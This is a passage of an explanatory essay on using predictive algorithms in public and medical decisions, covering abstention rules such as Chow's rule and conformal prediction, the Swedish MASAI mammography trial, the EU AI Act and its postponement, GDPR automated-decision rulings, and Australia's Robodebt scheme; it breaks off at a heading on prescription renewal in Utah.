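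Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without help, so the benefit of help is harder to estimate than the risk. The office could run an experiment to estimate it. Otherwise it has to assume that, among people with the same record, those who got help in the past were no different from those who didn't. The assumption fails if caseworkers chose the people who seemed keenest.

A US programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with the highest scores to attend employment services. When an office had too few places for everyone with the same score, it chose among them at random, which created something close to an experiment. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2003 analysis by Black and others found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much people benefited from the services,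 and that people at moderate risk of a long claim benefited most. Many of those who found work early did so around the time their compulsory sessions were due to begin, so part of the benefit may have come from people's wish to avoid the sessions.

Past help can also distort a prediction. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated hospital patients with asthma as less likely than others to be readmitted. Doctors had been sending many of these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that gave asthma patients less treatment because of their low scores would put them in danger.

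In 2015, Kleinberg and others argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, you need to know only whether it will rain, because you already know what an umbrella does and carrying one doesn't change the weather. One of their examples was hip and knee replacement, which does little for patients who die soon afterwards. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to others would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

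Wang and colleagues object that almost 80% of the patients who lost their place for a hip replacement would lose it because of a wrong prediction. This overstates the harm, since other patients would get those operations. Their stronger objection is that the model predicts only the risk of death, and two patients with the same risk may gain very different amounts from a new hip. For the sepsis alarm, a prediction of risk is closer to being enough, because doctors already know that early treatment helps septic patients.

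### Tasks that belong to people

Better data or experiments could weaken most of these objections, but they would not answer Joseph Weizenbaum's. Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued for limits on what people ought to ask computers to do. *The Limits of Computation* traces this position partly to his reflections on ELIZA. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book as being about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, gives legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as examples.

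Weizenbaum's argument did not depend on AI being impossible. A developer can respond to the complaint that a program misjudges legal cases by building a better program. But a higher test score would not address the objection that the state owes a defendant judgment by another human being, who knows what prison would mean and can answer for the sentence.

He also worried that technical reasoning was displacing moral reasoning. A University of St Andrews slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells one of his stories, about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think it was enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

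Part of his case depends on the state of the technology. He thought large AI programs were incomprehensible, and a program that people could understand would address that concern.

On bail, Narayanan asks, without taking a side, whether jailing people for crimes they might commit, sometimes called "precrime", fails to treat them as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. This objection applies equally to a judge who detains someone on a hunch, so anyone who accepts it should want to change the bail law rather than replace the algorithm with a judge.

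Following Weizenbaum's principle can lead to more harmful mistakes. If judges wrongly convict ten people where a program would wrongly convict five, keeping the judges sends five more innocent people to prison. Someone who holds the principle has to accept such harm or say how much of it would justify an exception.

### Judges, rules and lotteries

Human decision-makers have many of the faults that Wang and colleagues find in algorithms. Judges hear about arrests but not undetected crimes, they can misjudge an unfamiliar population, and defendants can rarely inspect how judges reach their conclusions. The critics accept much of this. Narayanan writes that ordinary job interviews are not very effective either, and Wang and colleagues allow that a system may be legitimate if every alternative shares its faults or does other serious harm. This brings their position close to that of people who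 would use AI wherever it outperforms humans, since both positions depend on comparing AI with the alternatives. The two sides still disagree about who should have to prove what, and about which alternatives to consider.

The bail study described above compared an algorithm with judges, both of which sent people to jail, but courts have other options. Reminding defendants of their court dates, for example, makes them more likely to appear. Detaining fewer people may also be better than choosing more accurately whom to detain. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify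 people who pose such a risk. Their argument gives more weight to false alarms in the threshold formula, and a court that accepted it would release many more people whichever algorithm it used.

Institutions could also go back to simple rules. Wang and colleagues praise the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which gave priority to broad groups such as health workers and the elderly. People could understand the groups, argue about them and work out when their turn would come. But simple rules also lead to mistakes. An organised group can lobby for its own category, and agencies seldom test whether their categories achieve their purpose. According to one study that Narayanan mentions, vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved far more lives, though this would also have rewarded people for taking risks.

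Another alternative is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If the employment office in the example drew 100 names from its 300 jobseekers, it would prevent about nine cases of long unemployment. It would prevent four by choosing the people at highest risk, and could prevent 20 by choosing those who benefit most. Ranking by risk would do better than a lottery if the course cut everyone's risk by a quarter. It would then prevent 20 cases, and the lottery about 12. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit bail, because the law should treat similar defendants alike.

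### When help is scarce

The case for prediction is strongest when an agency has little help to give and wants it to reach the people who are worst off. For *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) trained a model on German records to predict how long new jobseekers would remain unemployed. Its predictions accounted for only 15% of the variation in outcomes (*R*² = 0.15). Even so, if caseworkers could screen just 10% of jobseekers, using the model to choose them would find 28% of the people who went on to be unemployed for more than a year, compared with about 10% for a lottery. If caseworkers could screen 25%, they would find 56%.

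Once an office has a modest model, though, a better one may be a poor use of its money. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues define a "prediction-access ratio", which divides the gain from screening more people by the gain from predicting better. In their mathematical model, equal small increases in screening capacity and in *R*² favour capacity as long as

- *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85,
- the people the agency wants to find make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and
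- the agency can screen no more people than that group contains.

If extra capacity helps twice as much as an improvement in prediction, it is the better investment only while it costs less than twice as much. Better predictions help most when an agency has been choosing almost at random, or when its predictions are already nearly perfect. On the German data, a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off than the complex model did.

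These results are a good argument against ruling out prediction for every kind of decision. They give little support for using it in bail decisions, because Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat false alarms as harmless, which is reasonable when the result is an extra meeting with a caseworker but plainly wrong when it is a month in jail. The researchers also count how many of the worst-off people the office finds, but not whether its help works for them.

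An agency that waits for more accurate predictions may end up helping fewer people. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models an agency that learns more about each person every month. Meanwhile, the people at highest risk are the most likely to lose their homes or drop out of school before help arrives. Those who remain are harder to tell apart, so the agency's ranking can get worse even as its estimate for each person improves. When risks are very unequal or the budget is large, the agency does better to act early on rough predictions.

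### Where critics and researchers now agree

The 35 signatories of Liu and colleagues' paper include all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*; Perdomo, who worked on the German study; Recht, who wrote about Meehl; and Mark Sendak, whose research includes a sepsis warning system. They agree that accuracy on past data rarely justifies using a system, and that institutions should measure what happens to people once staff start acting on its predictions.

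A risk score does not by itself keep students in school. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Wisconsin gave its schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, but little guidance on how to act on it, and a study found weak effects or none. The Wisconsin evidence is less secure because that study was observational.

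The signatories also agree that an agency may have good moral reasons to help the worst-off first, even when others would gain more, provided it makes that choice openly. They recommend comparing complex models with simple ones, and considering lotteries or more funding before building any model. They don't settle how often an institution should do without prediction. Kleinberg, the best-known defender of prediction in this debate, is not a signatory.

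If governments adopted Wang and colleagues' rule, courts could not use risk scores to detain people, and counties could not use them to choose which families to investigate, until somebody had answered the 27 questions. Hospitals could probably keep a sepsis alarm if they showed that its alerts led to better care. The rule would not apply to programs that read X-rays, or to language models that doctors ask about possible causes of a patient's symptoms, because neither predicts a person's future. Weizenbaum's principle would keep machines from judging legal cases or treating psychotherapy patients, however well they performed. Neither argument settles how much authority a permitted system should have over a case in which it may well be wrong.

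## The case for letting a system act when confident and hand over the rest

People who hold the third view would have a hospital choose case by case between the system and a doctor, based on the system's own uncertainty. The system would act when its confidence is high and well founded, and a doctor would handle the other cases. The X-ray study described above shows the appeal of this, because the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well overall but made different mistakes.

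Researchers call letting a system act when confident and hand over the rest selective prediction. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues explain that a model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong can be more accurate on the cases it answers, while people spend time on only a small number of cases. The system needs a rule for when to abstain.

### Chow's rule

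The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the machine with the lowest expected total weight. He published a more general treatment in 1970.

Let *q* be the probability that the system's best answer is right, C_E the cost of an error and C_H the cost of handing the case over, and let correct answers cost nothing. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C_E. Handing over costs C_H whatever the truth turns out to be. The system should therefore answer when (1 − *q*) × C_E is no more than C_H, which rearranges to

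*q* ≥ 1 − C_H / C_E.

If an error is 20 times as bad as handing a case over, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A system with 90% confidence should hand the case over, even though it is probably right. If an error were only five times as bad, the threshold would fall to 0.80.

The rule does not need exact probabilities, only estimates that fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

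One kind of error is often worse than another. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss and hand over if that loss exceeds C_H, the loss from handing over. Suppose again that missing a case of sepsis carries a loss of 9, a false alarm 1, and calling a doctor 0.3. If the chance of sepsis is *p*, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 9*p*, which is below 0.3 when *p* is under about 3%. Treating has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, which is below 0.3 when *p* is over 70%. Between about 3% and 70%, the system should call the doctor. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds have the same structure, with a test in place of the doctor.

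### How many cases to answer

With a stricter threshold, the system makes fewer errors but also answers fewer cases. The table shows an imaginary, perfectly calibrated system handling 1,000 cases. Its confidence is 99% in 600 cases, 96% in 200, 80% in 150 and 60% in 50. Each error counts as a loss of 20 and each handover as a loss of 1.

| The system answers if its confidence is at least | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Total cost |
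|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 64 | 6.4% | 1,280 |
| 80% | 950 | 44 | 4.6% | 930 |
| 96% | 800 | 14 | 1.75% | 480 |
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 520 |

Answering 800 cases, as Chow's threshold of 0.95 implies, gives the lowest total loss from errors and handovers. Answering only 600 gives the lowest error rate but a higher total loss, because it sends people another 200 cases that the system would nearly always get right. A developer who advertises the error rate without the share of cases answered therefore tells a hospital very little. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the share of cases handed over, so that buyers can see the trade-off.

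Institutions that find it hard to weigh a doctor's time against a patient's injury can instead set a maximum error rate for the cases the system answers, or a minimum share of cases it must answer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers a similar limit for situations where people can process cases only so fast. Franc and colleagues prove that setting a penalty for handing over a case, a maximum error rate or a minimum share all lead to the same kind of policy. The system ranks cases by the expected loss of its best answer and answers those below a cutoff. In the table, a clinic that wants an error rate below 2% and a clinic whose doctors have time for 200 cases would choose the same row.

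### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing over a case, although a doctor who receives the case can also get it wrong. Learning to defer drops this assumption by modelling the person's errors as well as the system's. The system hands over a case only if the expected penalty for the person's mistakes, plus the penalty for using the person's time, is lower than the expected penalty for its own mistakes.

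Suppose an error counts as a loss of 20 and using a doctor's time counts as a loss of 0.5. The system is 80% sure about one scan, of a kind that the doctor reads correctly 70% of the time. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 if the system reads the scan and 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 = 6.5 if the doctor does, so the system should keep it. The system is 90% sure about another scan, of a kind that the doctor reads correctly 99% of the time. The expected loss is 2 for the system and 0.7 for the doctor, so the doctor should read this one. The system therefore keeps the scan it is less sure about, whereas Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.95 would have handed over both.

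In the X-ray study, for example, letting the first radiologist overrule the algorithms when they all reported a collapsed lung would have done more harm than good, if missing a collapsed lung is much worse than raising a false alarm.

The method needs more data than Chow's rule. To learn where a doctor is weak, developers need the doctor's answers to many past cases, along with the correct answers. A hospital that already hands over only difficult cases will have no record of how its doctors would have done on the easy ones. The estimates also go out of date when staff leave or gain experience. How well people handle the cases they receive has to be tested separately.

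### Conformal prediction

All these rules depend on the system's probabilities, which may be wrong. Conformal prediction can limit errors without relying on those probabilities being right. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as making no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

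*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version, split conformal prediction, using the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 999 patients for calibration and an error allowance of 10%, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train any model on past patients to predict the fall in blood pressure.
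2. Take 999 other past patients and calculate how far the model's prediction was from each one's true result.
3. Sort these 999 errors by size and take the 900th smallest, because (1 − 0.10) × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose it is 6 points.
4. Give each new patient a range that extends 6 points either side of the model's prediction. If the model predicts a fall of 12, the range is 6 to 18.

Step 3 follows from ranking the new patient's error, which is still unknown, with the other 999. If the new patient comes from the same population, that error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 6 points and the range contains the true result.

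The guarantee holds for any model. A poor model makes larger errors, so its ranges are wider, but they still contain the true value at least 90% of the time. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration patients. With 999 patients in the set, the rate for any one set will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

The guarantee depends on the old and new patients being exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If the hospital starts treating a different population or changes its equipment, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

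The same method works for diagnoses. In step 2, the error becomes one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. In step 4, the system lists every diagnosis whose error would be no larger than the 900th smallest error. A hospital could let the system act when the list contains one diagnosis and call a doctor when it contains several. This links the method to selective prediction, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explores.

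Letting the system act alone whenever its list has only one diagnosis would be less safe than the 10% error limit suggests. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients get a list of several diagnoses that always includes the right one. The guarantee allows about 100 of the 1,000 lists to omit the right diagnosis, and all 100 could belong to the other 500 patients, for whom the system acts alone. Its error rate for those patients would then be 20%. A hospital that wants to limit errors in the cases the system decides has to test those cases separately.

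### Averages and individuals

Even when the overall guarantee holds, the ranges can perform poorly for some patients. If they are right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and for 70% of the rest, the overall figure is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the doctor's statements are never right for patients under 25 but are right often enough for older patients to meet the overall guarantee.

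A system can meet a 90% guarantee while missing every case of a rare condition such as sepsis. At the Oregon site, where 7.1% of visits involved sepsis, a system that listed only "not septic" for every patient would be right almost 93% of the time.

Each patient would want a 90% guarantee for people exactly like them. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about how outcomes relate to patients' records. When the records include continuous measurements such as weight, a new patient will almost never match a past one exactly. The data then can't rule out that people with exactly this record respond very differently from people with nearly the same one. A range that allows for every such possibility has to be infinitely wide on average.

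Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, that ranges be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however anyone defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges right for at least 99.5% of all patients. Then even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, that tenth has a miss rate of at most 5%. Such ranges are usually much too wide to be useful, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions.

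Guarantees are possible for groups defined in advance. A hospital can, for instance, divide its patients by age and sex and repeat the procedure in each group, provided each has enough past patients for calibration. A group with 99 of them would use the 90th smallest error, while one with fewer than nine would get an infinite range. Barber and colleagues also offer a method for overlapping groups, such as all patients similar to a given person. It gives each patient the widest range required by any group they belong to, and it works well only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data.

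*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes many later attempts to go beyond the average guarantee, all subject to the same basic limits. The proofs do not rule out good predictions for individuals. A doctor can reasonably assume, for example, that patients aged 46 and 47 respond to a drug in similar ways. Confidence in the prediction then depends on that assumption as well as the data, so a seller who promises a guarantee for each patient should state the assumption.

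### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI scores can safely be used to decide which cases get more human attention comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Europe. The trial tested whether software could choose which scans needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, 2025). In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The 342 women whose scans the software failed to analyse received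 standard care.

Besides allocating readers, the software let radiologists see the scores. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, once they had finished their own reading. If a scan had one of the very highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
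|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Only 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI (31) than without it (40), although a difference that small could be due to chance.

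Finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Another test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that these tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some were visible on the scan but the radiologist missed them, and others developed afterwards.

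Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, followed the women for interval cancers. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if the data excluded an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly met that standard. The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although an announcement on the medical news site ecancer presents the difference as a 12% reduction.

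Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were given the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups. Some of the improvement in sensitivity could come from detecting harmless tumours. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 found with AI and 67 without. But the number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not rise.

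The trial is strong evidence for reducing human effort where a score indicates low risk. At least one radiologist looked at every scan, so the trial did not test a system that acts alone. It also cannot separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of the scores and marks, which may have helped radiologists see more. Their judgment still mattered a great deal, as they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans had the highest scores. The trial used one country's screening programme, one make of scanner and one AI product, so other programmes may not get the same results.

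Several features make breast screening suitable for this approach. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, in programmes that are short of staff. A system can therefore save a lot of work by identifying scans that are very likely to be clear. The images are standardised, and the programme already employs people who can read the difficult ones. A recall leads to more tests rather than straight to surgery, so doctors can correct many false alarms before they cause serious harm. Biopsies and cancer registries reveal most errors within a couple of years. Bail decisions lack this last advantage because of the selective labels problem.

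### When confidence is wrong

The main objection to the third view is that a system's confidence can fail where people most need it. The system learns its confidence from the same data as its answers, so a gap in the data can make it both wrong and confident. Suppose a system with a confidence threshold of 95% assesses 100 patients with an unfamiliar disease. It has 97% confidence in each answer, so it answers all 100 cases, but it gets 40 wrong. If each error counts as a loss of 20 and each handover as a loss of 1, the total loss is 800, compared with 100 for handing over every case.

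Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones, which helps explain this failure. When similar patients have different outcomes, an ordinary model can often signal the ambiguity by giving a probability near 50%. But most ordinary models, including decision trees and standard neural networks, learn how records relate to outcomes, not which records are common, so they may give a very confident answer to a case unlike any they were trained on.

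One reply is to add a separate program that checks for novelty. For example, it can count the training cases close to the new one and send the new case to a person if there are too few. Developers can attach such a filter to any existing model, and staff can see why the system did not answer. Another method is to train several models and hand over cases on which they disagree. Both methods can miss cases that a person should handle. A patient's record may look ordinary because nobody recorded the unusual fact, and models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

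Developers can also correct for errors they know about. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. If a sepsis model's confidence is too high when it rules the disease out, a hospital could require 99% confidence for "not septic" and 95% for "septic". This helps with errors that recur in past data, but not with the unfamiliar disease. Changed conditions cause similar problems, and for language models it is also unclear whether stated confidence is related to accuracy at all.

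Breast screening gives some idea of how serious the problem is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* examined Norwegian scans with the version of Transpara that MASAI used. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the women who later developed an interval cancer would have had their scans read by only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%).

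These figures weaken the case less than they seem to. Some of the interval cancers were probably not visible at the time of the scans, so no reader could have found them. The Norwegian programme had also missed all of them, and the software gave its highest score to nearly half of them. A second radiologist who spends less time on low-scoring scans might miss a few cancers there, but the final MASAI results suggest that the AI-supported procedure as a whole missed no more than double reading did, within the trial's margin.

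Supporters of the third view can add that a system that cannot abstain would make the same confident errors, plus many that abstaining prevents. This is right when comparing two automated systems. It is less persuasive when the alternative is a doctor who sees every patient, because the doctor might have noticed the unfamiliar disease.

MASAI had a radiologist read every scan, which limits the harm from a wrong low score but also the savings. To save more, a hospital could let the system answer some cases alone and have people check a random sample of them. If they check 300 and find no errors, the hospital can be about 95% sure that the overall error rate in those cases is below 1%. But a sample this small will usually miss rare failures. The hospital is more likely to find them if it samples small groups of patients more heavily, as long as somebody knows which groups to look for.

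## The case for permission by rule: tested systems, responsible people and a right to appeal

A hospital that lets a system act alone on its most confident answers has to trust either the system's confidence or the company's assurance that it is well founded. People who hold the fourth view would rely on neither. A system can't report a gap in its data that it can't detect, and a company has a reason to test its product where it does well. Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model, for example, were too optimistic. On this view, public authorities and the institutions that use a system should set limits on its use and demand evidence before the first real decision. A named person should answer for how staff use the system, and anyone affected by a decision should be able to contest it.

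Testing and appeals make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Tests can miss a rare fault, but a person harmed by it may know exactly which fact the system got wrong. Appeals reveal only errors that people notice and resent. A patient whose sepsis the system missed, for example, doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Many people who could appeal never do. If an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people and one in ten appeals, at least 900 of the errors stand.

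### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies this approach to systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are parts of products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in an annex, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. The classification depends more on a system's purpose than on its technology. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system that decides who is eligible for a benefit is high-risk, but one that only recommends which office should assess the application is not. The Act also bans a few uses, such as predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and it exempts military systems.

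Under *Article 9* of the Act, developers must identify a system's foreseeable risks, reduce them, and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use. They must also test the system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, so that nobody can pick a standard to fit the results. The remaining risk has to be "acceptable", but the Act sets no figure, so developers still have to make the kind of value judgment that Rudner described.

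Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must also reduce feedback loops as far as possible. For example, if a benefits office investigates only the people its model flags, its new records will show fraud only among those people, and a model that learns from those records will flag the same sort of people again.

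*Article 14* of the Act requires human oversight, meaning that a person has the duty and power to check, override or stop the system. Developers must design the system so that this person can interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. Under *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though these measures do not guarantee that they will catch errors. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a system from the annex helps to make a decision about them. If the organisation has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.

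Article 27 requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before the system's first use. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to organisations that score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how oversight will work and how people can complain. They send the result to a regulator but don't have to wait for its approval. For most uses in the annex, developers also certify their own compliance with the Act. The Act is therefore weaker than a medicines law, under which a company can't sell a drug until a regulator has examined the evidence. It is closer to a duty to keep good records and show them on request.

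Under *Article 86*, someone harmed by a decision based on a system in the annex can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation helps them to appeal, but the article does not give them a right to appeal. The Act also lets people complain to a regulator, which can act against an unlawful system, but they need another law to get the decision itself changed.

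### The new dates

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The Regulation also settled what happens to systems already on the market when the duties begin.

| High-risk system | When the duties start |
|---|---|
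| New system for a purpose in the annex, such as benefits or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Any other older system | Only if its design changes significantly |

The exemption for older systems is generous because it covers later copies of the same model. A company that sells one copy of its credit-scoring model in November 2027 can keep selling it to private lenders for years without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't change the design. This rewards the company for not improving a model that may be growing less accurate as borrowers change.

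The amendments leave the duties described above largely intact but loosen some requirements around them. Organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI, but need not ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. For products such as medical devices, the Commission can waive requirements that other EU laws already cover equally well. One change should improve testing by letting more organisations, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. A model that never uses applicants' ethnicity can still treat an ethnic group unfairly, and nobody can measure this without knowing who belongs to the group.

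The right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026 because lawmakers did not postpone that part of the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. Anyone who demands an explanation before then may first have to argue that the right is already in effect.

### When a score counts as the decision

Europeans have had a related protection since 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 bars organisations from making decisions about people solely by automated means if the decisions have legal effects or affect people in a similarly serious way. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person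 can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, since one company could calculate a score and another could have a clerk sign the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked the agency how it had reached that score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted her data, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

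The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would have to explain to the borrower a score whose calculation it had never seen, while SCHUFA, which knew the calculation, would have no duty to explain it.

Under this ruling, an institution's behaviour matters, not its written procedures. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 40, the score determines the decision, regardless of who signs the letter. If it refuses 55 of them after looking at their savings and employment, the bank has a better claim to be deciding for itself. The court did not set a threshold between these two cases, so national courts will have to work it out.

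California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions raises the same difficulty. Without something like the SCHUFA test, an employer could satisfy such a ban by having a manager approve the system's list of names in a few seconds, even though that approval adds very little to the decision.

The GDPR also gives people a right to information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025, in the case of a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice held that a company can't satisfy this right by handing over a formula. It must explain in an understandable way which data it used and how. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the AI Act's right to an explanation matters only where the GDPR provides none. In practice, that should mean cases where a person really makes the decision, with a system's help.

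### Who has to prove the mistake

A right to contest a decision is worth little if the person has to prove the machine wrong with evidence they no longer have. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. A computer divided a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

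Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The computer spread his yearly income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Averaging might have been a reasonable way to choose cases for an official to investigate. Officials had once used it that way, and asked employers for the real figures. Under Robodebt, the government instead wrote to the recipients and expected them to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, it recorded a debt against them. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and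 cruel" in 2023.

The fourth view should therefore require an institution to support its claim before anyone needs to appeal. The institution holds the data and knows the method, and it can check one employer's records more easily than a thousand former employees can find their payslips. People who were poor or ill were also the least likely to fight a debt, so the government could not judge from a low number of appeals how many debts were right.

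### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as devices, and its rules link scope to evidence by requiring more evidence from developers when doctors can check less. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption and no longer expects software to offer a list of options where only one would make clinical sense.

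The FDA also accepts plans for future changes. The plan describes how the developer intends to update a model, how it will test each update and what results the update must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without applying again. This avoids the problem with the EU's exemption for older systems, which gives companies a reason not to update their models.

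### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

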